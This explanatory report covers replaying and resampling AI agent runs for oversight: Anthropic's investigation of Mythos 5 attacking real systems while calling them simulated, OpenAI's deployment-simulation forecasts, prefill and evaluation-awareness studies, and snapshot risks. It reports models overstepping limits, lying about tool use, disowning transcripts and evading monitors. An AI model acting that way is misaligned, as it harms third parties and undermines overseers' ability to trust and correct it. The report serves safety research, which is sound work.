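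Resampling an incident can't explain why a model came to have these tendencies, because it varies the model's context and leaves the model itself unchanged. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's training for an explanation and found no single cause. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on tasks where the right response to a legitimate obstacle was to accept failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable, a decision it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more training on such tasks scored an average of about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

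It is harder to establish what Mythos 5 believed. A biased reading of the evidence may have convinced it that the internet was a simulation. It may instead have recognized that the systems were real and written excuses. Or it may have had no settled view, and the remarks about a simulation accompanied a course of action it had already chosen.

The explicit line about the public internet counts against complete indifference, since it stopped the original plan. The weaker cues are compatible with all three accounts. A model that already knew the truth would have had no reason to change its behaviour, and neither would one that still thought a simulation was likely enough to justify going on. The contradictory answers to follow-up questions show that some of the model's statements weren't honest reports of a stable belief, but they don't show which ones, or whether it had a stable belief to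 report.

Interpretability tools provided a little more evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real. The investigators also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model described its actions as harmless. But in those answers the model was arguing that it was in a simulation, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text it was writing. Anthropic regards the evidence as inconclusive, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

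Intent is similarly hard to establish by resampling, which measures how likely an attack was, not whether the model meant harm. In all four incidents, the investigators found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, but they reached that conclusion mostly by reading what the models wrote and did.

This uncertainty doesn't matter for some decisions. A company that wants to know whether a clearer notice would have prevented an attack can test the notice directly. The uncertainty matters more when the company is deciding how far to trust the model's future explanations, because a monitor that reads the chain of thought depends on them.

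### How much outsiders can check

Resampling can only begin once someone has found an incident. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts with internet access. The company discovered the omission in August while gathering material for an outside review, and found the fourth incident in the missed transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring about incidents involving the internet, but the scan was not designed to find other kinds of harm.

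Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so others can build on its analysis. Anyone can check whether the quoted reasoning is representative, or continue the run with their own model. Repeating the central experiments requires access to Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards, which most researchers don't have. When it disclosed the first three incidents, the company said it could not yet release the other transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations.

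An independent review could fill some of these gaps. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

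By early December 2026, METR had not published a report on the incidents. It did publish *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose Anthropic's cuts.

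The incident review may have different terms. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing access to the models as well as the transcripts. With access to the models, METR could run the longer continuations needed to find out whether the internal research model would eventually have stopped.

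## Can replaying old conversations forecast a new model's behaviour?

Anthropic reran its incident transcripts with newer models, but it had picked those transcripts because an older model went wrong in them, so the reruns can't show how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use. To estimate that before a release, a company needs a representative sample of what people ask its models to do, which conversations with its current model provide. OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026, starts from such conversations. OpenAI describes the method as replaying them, but it is a form of resampling.

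### From old conversations to a forecast

OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations, cuts each conversation off after the chosen message, and has the unreleased model reply. An automated auditor then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking, and OpenAI adds these to the list of kinds it tracks. For each kind on the list, a grading model uses a fixed prompt to flag replies, and the share it flags is the forecast of how often the released model will misbehave in that way. After the release, OpenAI checks the forecast by applying the same prompts to real replies.

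*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or extremist propaganda, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

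The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they registered new forecasts, a day before they looked at the real rates. They therefore couldn't have fitted either set to those rates, although the final set came after the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

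To protect privacy, OpenAI used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, chats from business accounts and its own employees, and everything sent through its API. Software then removed account identifiers and other personal details, although stored transcripts remain a privacy risk. For technical reasons, the researchers also excluded conversations with attached files.

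The forecasts therefore cover only part of how people use the models. If a company had built its invoice agent on OpenAI's programming interface, none of the agent's runs would be in the sample. The filtering can also distort the grading. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, says that removing identifying details may have caused some responses to be wrongly flagged as containing fabricated facts.

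### How the forecasts turned out

The researchers compared the simulation with a test OpenAI already used, a set of challenging prompts that earlier models had answered badly. They did this for nine kinds of disallowed content over three successive model changes. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while the challenging prompts did so in 7.

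Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so they gave no prediction of direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven times. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16. The simulation is probably the better guide to direction, but the number of cases is small.

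A forecast of the rate itself is more useful, since it tells a company how much misbehaviour to expect. The researchers measured the error as a ratio:

error = the larger of (forecast ÷ real rate) and (real rate ÷ forecast)

The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model, they had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences.

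A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others. Any forecast that gets the common and rare ones roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. When compared with the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation has a correlation of about 0.88, and a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates has a correlation of about 0.87.

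Before looking at the outcomes, the researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption of unchanged rates. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count:

loss = −[*K* × ln(*p*) + (*N* − *K*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the forecast rate, and *K* is the number of bad replies among *N* real ones. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the prediction failed. A few kinds of misbehaviour had a large influence on this result. The rates below are per 100,000 replies:

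| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common, an increase that a forecast of unchanged rates would have missed. It did badly on fabricated facts and worse on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It predicted that both would be less common than in GPT-5.2, but both became more common. Its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low.

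The simulation had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This doesn't help a company much before a release, because the company doesn't yet know which rates will change. If the simulation predicts a large increase, the company has to decide whether to believe it, and OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make that harder.

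The simulation also estimated rates better than the challenging prompts did for six of nine kinds of content. The researchers don't count this as a confirmed prediction because they corrected two mistakes in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, though both corrections made the simulation look worse.

Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers know of in these releases. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it in that model's simulated replies. An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. The researchers infer from this that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the auditor notices anything that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only example that supports this assumption is calculator hacking, which is a fairly common behaviour.

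### Why the simulated environment caused the largest errors

A forecast can be wrong because people write different things to the new model than they wrote to the old one. It can also be wrong because the simulation doesn't run the model as ChatGPT does. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations inside the simulation. With the resulting rate, called the rerun rate here, the total error splits into two factors:

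forecast ÷ real = (forecast ÷ rerun) × (rerun ÷ real)

The forecast and the rerun rate come from the same model in the same simulation, so the first factor measures the effect of using older conversations. The second factor compares the same model's simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversations, so it measures the effect of the environment.

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the real rate of misbehaviour is 20, the rerun rate is 5 and the forecast is 10. The simulated environment makes the rate four times too low, and using older conversations then doubles it. The forecast is then half the real rate, which hides how inaccurate the simulation is.

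The environment was responsible for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to run the model and the software behind ChatGPT. Using older conversations caused less error, probably because people made much the same requests of GPT-5.4 as of GPT-5.2. It might cause more after a big change to the product.

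Newer conversations may give better forecasts. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks, so the variation doesn't come only from users.

By July, the simulation had improved. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median environment error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour such as deception. To predict changes, OpenAI now runs the old and new models through the same simulation and compares the results. This cancels out errors that affect both models equally, but not errors that affect only the new model. The improvements also made the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 incomparable with its real rates, so OpenAI couldn't fairly check them.

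### Do simulated conversations look like tests?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. To find out whether a model could recognise simulated chats as tests, the researchers compared these chats with real ones and with six groups of traditional tests. GPT-5.2 produced all the replies, and separate copies of it classified the conversations.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real chats | Simulated chats | Traditional tests |
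|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Traditional tests often had obvious signs that they were tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The simulated chats lacked these signs because real users had written the messages. But GPT-5.2 had itself written the earlier replies in its simulated chats, so the comparison doesn't measure prefill awareness, a model's ability to notice that someone else wrote or altered its earlier turns. This ability could matter when a new model continues an old model's conversation.

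### Simulating an agent's tools

A chat transcript contains most of what a model needs to answer the next message, but an agent also needs tool results. An unreleased model could do harm on live systems, so OpenAI has another language model simulate these results.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, all with a complete record of the code at the time. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, GPT-5.5 generated the new continuations, and GPT-5.4 supplied the tool results. To make these results more realistic, the researchers gave the simulating model four aids:

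- **The original run.** If the agent repeats a command, the simulator can return the recorded result. It can also reproduce temporary failures, which often lead agents to misbehave.
- **A copy of the code.** The simulator can run commands in a container that holds the project as it was then, provided they need no network or other outside state.
- **Past tool results.** A searchable database contains tool calls from other runs and what they returned.
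- **Read-only access to online services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

A discriminator, another GPT-5.4 model, then received the start of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four; guessing would give 50%. Each aid helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

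This result shows only that one model couldn't tell the endings apart, and a stronger one might. A simulated result can also be realistic but wrong. If the invoice agent asks about the new bank account, a simulated manager might approve or reject it, and the agent's next action depends on the answer. Comparing misbehaviour rates with those in real runs tests this more directly. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 continue its own earlier runs and found that the rates matched the real ones, though only just within the margin of error.

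The original run is also least useful when the new model does something the old one never tried, so the simulation is least reliable where the two models differ most. If the new invoice agent looks up the supplier's phone number to confirm the account, for example, the original run contains no result for the simulation to return.

OpenAI has since used the method for two major releases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted more severe misbehaviour than for GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' real use showed an increase of similar size. This supports the method, but the forecast wasn't based purely on the old model's runs, because some starting points came from employees' work with an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

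OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. Astra's count was 53% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70%. In one of the flagged Astra continuations, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

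Astra's real improvement may have been smaller than this, for two reasons. First, its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags on the tasks where neither model showed such awareness, but a model may have suspected a test without writing it down. Second, a discriminator chose Astra's simulated runs as the real ones only 42.6% of the time, so they were somewhat recognisable as simulations.

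The other reason is that the monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because the monitor missed more. This matters less for highly destructive actions, which OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor can usually recognise without seeing the chain of thought.

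### What outside evaluators can do

Only OpenAI can sample its private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, collected by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misalignment with those in real use.

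Replaying WildChat conversations gave weaker but still useful forecasts. For the three models in the main paper, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. The replays also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the conversations predate that behaviour.

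Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

The method worked much less well for misbehaviour related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds in this group as for the rest. WildChat contains few agent tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

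Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings closely matched. This could mean that ordinary chats show how a model would behave when more is at stake, or that both methods mostly measure general quality. GPT-5.4 might also favour OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll got nearly the same ranking with a second judge, but it was also an OpenAI model.

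### Rare harms and harms that develop gradually

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations. A sample of a million conversations would have about a 9.5% chance of including an instance, but a service with 100 million conversations a month would have about ten instances a month.

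The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. If 1% of real conversations are risky, a company could take half its sample from them and calculate

overall rate = 0.01 × rate in risky conversations + 0.99 × rate in the others

Replaying old conversations can forecast a new model's behaviour only if the company can tell which conversations are risky, and if the old ones contain situations that would trigger the harm. They may not, because people may give a more capable model tasks they never gave its predecessor.

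Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour can recreate some of these situations. UK AISI put Astra in simulated security exercises that were very hard to solve and where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by submitting malicious code to other people's software projects. The rate of severe flags in the simulated coding work was 0.063%. The two rates measure different behaviours, and Astra sometimes recognised that the exercise was simulated. But a company that relied only on a sample of ordinary coding tasks could easily have missed the problem.

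Harms that develop over several turns are also hard to forecast, because the simulation generates only the new model's next reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates. However, the graders in the study marked only the last reply, which suits misbehaviour visible in a single message. A user who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot may be responding to dozens of replies that each look harmless. To forecast this, OpenAI would have to simulate the user as well, and any mistake in the simulated user's reactions would carry over into the next turn.

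## Can a model tell that it is being replayed?

Forecasts from old conversations and experiments on restored runs are useful only if the model behaves roughly as it would in a live run. It may behave differently if it recognises that someone else wrote or altered its earlier turns (prefill awareness), that its surroundings are simulated (a form of evaluation awareness), or that this exact moment has happened before and its response is being resampled.

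A model that recognises inserted text has not necessarily recognised a test, because developers also insert the start of a reply as an ordinary way to control its format, as Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* describes. A model can also suspect a test when nobody has inserted anything. Fortune (2025) reported, based on Anthropic's technical report, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested.

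### Does a restored model remember earlier draws?

A language model computes each token from its weights and the text in its context. Generating a continuation doesn't change the weights, and the text of one draw never enters the context of the next. After an exact restore, the hundredth draw therefore starts from the same input as the first, with no trace of the draws before it. Some companies store a model's intermediate calculations so that a repeated prompt runs faster, but those calculations follow from the same text and hold no information about earlier draws.

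A model that gets the same input as in the original run may still suspect a replay, but it was just as likely to suspect one at that point the first time. The suspicion is therefore part of the behaviour the overseer wants to measure and doesn't distort the estimate.

A model needs a clue from outside the restored state to work out that a moment is repeating. The invoice agent might see from the date that the deadline has passed. It might open the manager's inbox and find a message that it has no record of sending, or learn from the bank that the payment has already gone through. An agent that keeps notes in a file outside the snapshot could read about its own earlier attempt. Planarian, the system by Guo and colleagues, deliberately tells the agent about earlier attempts. Training could also provide a clue, since Anthropic has published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack and a later model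 may have learned from it.

Which clues are available depends on the operation:

| Operation | Did someone else write earlier turns? | Are the surroundings simulated? | Are there traces of another attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling one message with the original model | No | No tools need to run | No |
| Edited resampling with simulated tools | Yes, if the edit is in the agent's own turn | Yes | Not normally |
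| A new model continuing an old model's run | Yes | Usually | Not normally |
| Rollback of a live run | No | No | Yes, in emails, payments and notes about the failure |

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether models notice that they are being replayed. Existing experiments test whether models recognise inserted text. A simple direct test would restore an agent into two copies of its environment, one clean and one with traces of an earlier attempt, and compare what it writes and does in each.

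### A test with harmless preferences

A model that refuses to continue a transcript about taking over the world may have noticed that it didn't write the transcript, or it may object to the content. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this ambiguity by asking questions such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They wrote 1,527 questions with the help of GPT-5, asked each in seven wordings, and kept only those the tested model answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

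The researchers then inserted text that argued for the option the model didn't prefer. They used the beginning of a chain of thought, the first 25 or so words of an answer, or a complete earlier reply followed by a request for a final answer. They measured two things:

- Detection means that the model, when asked afterwards, answers that some of its earlier text was not its own.
- Resistance means that the model's final answer departs from the position in the inserted text, whether or not the model mentions the insertion.

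The score for detection also takes false alarms into account:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of own text it accepts + share of inserted text it flags)

Opus 4.5 never flagged its own unaltered text, and it flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their kind. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on unaltered text and on insertions, was therefore between about 55% and 68%. Guessing would give 50%. Four of the eight models in the test, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, flagged almost nothing.

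Detection and resistance often came apart in Opus 4.5:

| Inserted text | Flagged it but followed it | Resisted it without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

Detection and resistance also depended on different features of the text. When another model rewrote the insertions in its own style, the odds that Opus 4.5 flagged them rose almost fivefold, but it resisted them about as often as before. Resistance depended mostly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference. Opus 4.5 resisted 49% of inserted reasoning on the harmless questions and 87% on questions about ethics and power-seeking, but its balanced accuracy at detecting insertions fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected, it usually blamed the question or described the inserted text as its own mistake. An overseer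 therefore can't conclude that a model has recognised an insertion just because it changes course.

How often a model detects an insertion also depends on the question it is asked. With the most effective prompting, which could include time to reason, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. This figure may not carry over to ordinary replays. Outsiders can't write into Claude's hidden reasoning, so the researchers put the text in the visible reply, behind a tag that marks the start of reasoning. When Opus 4.5 flagged such text, its explanation cited an unusual structure 97% of the time, mainly this tag. A harness that restores reasoning to its normal place would not create that clue.

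Smaller models are often wrong about their own text. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced ten open-weight models to begin their replies to harmful requests with a compliant opening. In cases where the opening changed whether the model refused, the models later said they had intended the reply 25.3% of the time on average. Their answers changed when the researchers asked about tampering instead of intention.

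### Models seldom raise the matter themselves

Wang and colleagues also gave 14 models the same 198 conversations in many versions, most with one assistant turn replaced by text from another source. When the models were asked to rate how suspicious a turn was, Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Given one replaced and one original turn, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. The tested models hadn't written the original turns either, so this measures whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't fit, not whether it can recognize its own writing.

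When the researchers simply asked the models to continue, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. In one case, they replaced a turn in a conversation about a Holocaust denier with a passage about a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked, but continued the conversation without mentioning the passage. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, likewise described the ability as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

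An overseer who searches the chain of thought for remarks about a replay will miss many cases where the model could have recognised one. But a lack of remarks doesn't show that the model did recognise the replay, because it may consider whether it is being replayed only when somebody asks.

### Why a model may disown a transcript

A denial is harder to interpret in agent runs. Wang and colleagues took 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying a model's weights without permission or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript off in its last quarter, had a model continue it, and asked the model whether it had written the earlier turns. Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of the transcripts.

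That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often Opus 4.5 would disown its own misbehaviour. The researchers couldn't measure this because it is difficult to get the model to produce such transcripts itself. The model may have recognised another author, or it may have reasoned that it would never do such things. The second would be a serious problem for an incident investigation, since a model could disown an attack it had carried out.

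The same researchers had proper controls for harmless tasks, and the results show that a high rate of denial can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the coding transcripts by other models, but also most of its own successful ones. Performance also differed between coding and chat. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 reached 80% balanced accuracy on coding transcripts and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 reached 41% and 74%.

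Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the task had gone well. In one case, Gemini read a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug, and replied that it remembered "the whole thinking process".

The replay software left another clue. When Inspect, UK AISI's testing tool, reloaded some of GPT-5.2's saved messages, it added a hidden tag containing an identification code. Inspect's transcript viewer didn't show the tag, but the model received it. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as evidence that it hadn't written the messages, saying it would not insert hidden tracking data into its replies. Removing the tags changed its attributions of chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. On coding transcripts, the difference was about 9 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance with only 47 transcripts.

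### Reacting to unfamiliar text without reporting it

A model's predictions can change when it reads someone else's text, even if its output never mentions the difference. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured this with the entropy, or spread, of a model's next-token probabilities. They had Llama-3.1-70B and four other models answer the same 20 prompts, then gave each model all the answers to read as if they were its own. Every model's predictions had the lowest entropy on its own answers. Across their tests, entropy was three to four times lower when a model continued its own text.

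The effect comes from post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. The version of Llama without post-training showed no clear difference between its own text and that of others. The effect also grew with model size, from almost absent at about two billion parameters to clearest at about 70 billion.

Part of the explanation is surprise. If a model gave a token probability *q*, the token's surprise is *S* = −ln(*q*). With *H* as the entropy before the token and *H′* as the entropy after it, the researchers found approximately

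(*H′* − *H*) / *H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*) / *H* + *β*

When a model samples its own tokens, their average surprise equals the entropy, so the first term averages zero. The constant *β* was strongly negative at the start of a chat reply, which means that entropy fell even after a token of ordinary surprise. Text by another author tends to contain more surprising tokens, which raise the entropy again. When the researchers directly altered the model's internal representation of surprise, the entropy moved in the expected direction.

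Llama could also report an insertion when asked, but by a different mechanism. Given the request "Think of a food", it usually settled on a food before writing its first word, and it could tell that an inserted opening about haggis didn't match. When the researchers replaced its stored calculations for the request with those for "Describe haggis", it no longer reported an insertion, even if they made the swap after it had finished its answer. The part of the swap that involved surprise and entropy had no effect on its verdict.

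A model that labels a transcript as its own may therefore still be reacting to unfamiliar text in it. Higher entropy could make resampled actions more varied than the model's natural behaviour, leading an overseer to overestimate how often rare actions occur and underestimate how often common ones do. The size of this effect in agents is unknown. Asvin G. and Lindsey used older open models and simple prompts, whereas an agent's context mixes its own text with large amounts of tool output.

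### Too reassuring or too alarming

A model that behaves better when it suspects a replay makes the results too reassuring. One that decides nothing around it is real, and that its actions therefore can't hurt anyone, may behave worse than it would in real use. If suspicion has the same effect in both settings, the size of the error is

error = (suspicion rate in replay − suspicion rate in real use) × (bad rate when suspicious − bad rate otherwise)

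Suppose the invoice agent hides the account number in 30% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 5% when it does. It suspects a test in 40% of replays and 10% of real runs, a difference of 0.3. The error is 0.3 × (5% − 30%) = −7.5 percentage points, so the overseer measures 20% when the real rate is 27.5%. If the agent instead hides the number in 60% of runs when it suspects a test, the error is +9 points, and the overseer measures 42% when the real rate is 33%.

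Suspicion does not harm the estimate if it is equally common in both settings. Models showed about as much evaluation awareness in OpenAI's simulated chats as in real ones, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about agents with simulated tools.

A model that recognises a test could plausibly behave either better or worse. In the tests with misaligned transcripts, GPT-5.2 declined to continue the misbehaviour about 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Wang and colleagues note that newer models may do better because they are better aligned, or because they recognise inserted text or a test. In Anthropic's simulated security exercises, by contrast, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

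Edited resampling that adds or removes a single sign of a replay is a better test of the error's direction than comparing suspicious draws with the rest. That comparison alone can't show the direction, because a model may become suspicious mainly in strange or dangerous situations, where it would behave differently anyway.

### Making replays harder to recognise

The most direct remedy is to let the model under test write its own earlier turns. This happens automatically when investigators resample an incident with the original model and leave its turns unedited. A company testing a new model can cut the old run earlier, or start from the user's first request, so that the new model writes more of the run. But a longer continuation needs more simulated tool results, which gives the model more chances to notice that its environment is fake.

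Having the same model write the text isn't enough if it does so under unusual instructions. In the preference test, Opus 4.5 had itself written the standard insertions after being told which option to argue for, and it still flagged up to 35% of them. When the researchers also gave it five of its ordinary replies to imitate, detection fell sharply:

| Inserted text | Flagged without examples | Flagged with examples |
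|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 0% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 0% |

Resistance fell less, so an insertion the model no longer flags may still not influence it as the overseer intended. Imitation by a different model is also less promising. In the test with 198 conversations, several models found paraphrased or imitated turns slightly more suspicious than plain replacements.

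Clean formatting is easier to achieve. The overseer can save the exact request the harness sent in the original run and compare it with the restored one, character by character, before generating any draws. This would have revealed Inspect's hidden tags, and it would also catch changes made by software that connects the harness to the model. For example, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept a conversation that ends with a partly written assistant turn. Agno's agent software avoids the error by adding a user message to the end, but that message wasn't in the original run. The restriction also stops outsiders from repeating some of the insertion tests on newer Claude models.

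More realistic tools can reduce the signs of simulation, as they did in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* when the tool simulator had extra aids. The overseer should also keep dates, logins and earlier messages consistent with the restored moment. Using live services removes the need to simulate them, but they may show traces of the first attempt, and the agent can do real harm through them.

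No replay with edits or simulated tools will be perfect, so overseers should measure whether the model notices the replay as well as how it behaves. To keep the questions from influencing the model's actions, they can let it act first, then ask in a separate copy of the run whether it wrote the earlier turns and whether it thinks the environment is real. To learn the false alarm rate, they need to ask the same questions about unaltered runs with similar content and success. Asking in several wordings is better than asking in one. Warning the model in advance about possible insertions is risky. When researchers did this with Opus 4.5, it abandoned 12% of its own earlier replies, compared with 1% without the warning.

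Models may react to a replay without reporting it, so the overseer also needs a check that doesn't depend on their answers. A company can have its current agent continue its own runs in the replay environment, then compare the rate of misbehaviour with the rate in real use. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 and found that the two rates were about the same. When they are, whatever the agent notices probably has little overall effect on how often it misbehaves. The company can't do this for an unreleased model, which has no real runs to compare with and may notice things that the current one misses.

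## What risks do stored agent states create?

A realistic replay requires a detailed copy of the original run, which may contain customers' bank details and a working login. A thief could read all of it. An attacker who can change the copy could mislead an investigator or alter what the agent does after a restore. Restoring an unaltered copy can also be dangerous, because its approvals and checks may no longer match what the agent is working on.

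### Secrets in a snapshot

| Part of the snapshot | What it may contain in the invoice run | What can go wrong if someone removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The supplier's account number, the manager's emails, a password that someone pasted into a message | The model reads different text, so resampling measures its behaviour in a different situation |
| Framework records | Access tokens, approvals | The agent can't continue with steps that depend on them |
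| Files | Invoices, the ledger, the browser's saved login | Programs fail or show a login page |
| Process memory | Decrypted documents, encryption keys | Programs crash or can't read their own data |

Memory is the hardest part of a snapshot to clean of sensitive data. *Kubelet Checkpoint API*, a documentation page for the widely used container management system Kubernetes, warns that a snapshot typically writes to disk everything the container's processes had in memory, including private data and possibly encryption keys. Most of this would otherwise disappear when the processes ended. CRIU's documentation describes a command that searches saved memory for a word or pattern. An investigator could use it to find out which program had read the new account number, but it could also help a thief look for passwords.

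Secrets are easier to remove from text, but removing them can spoil an experiment. If software replaces both account numbers in the invoice run with the word "account", the discrepancy disappears and the agent has nothing to report to the manager. Giving each number its own invented substitute preserves the discrepancy. The same substitutes must also appear in the files and in any simulated tool results, or the agent will see a third account number when the original run had only two.

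### Making a stolen snapshot less useful

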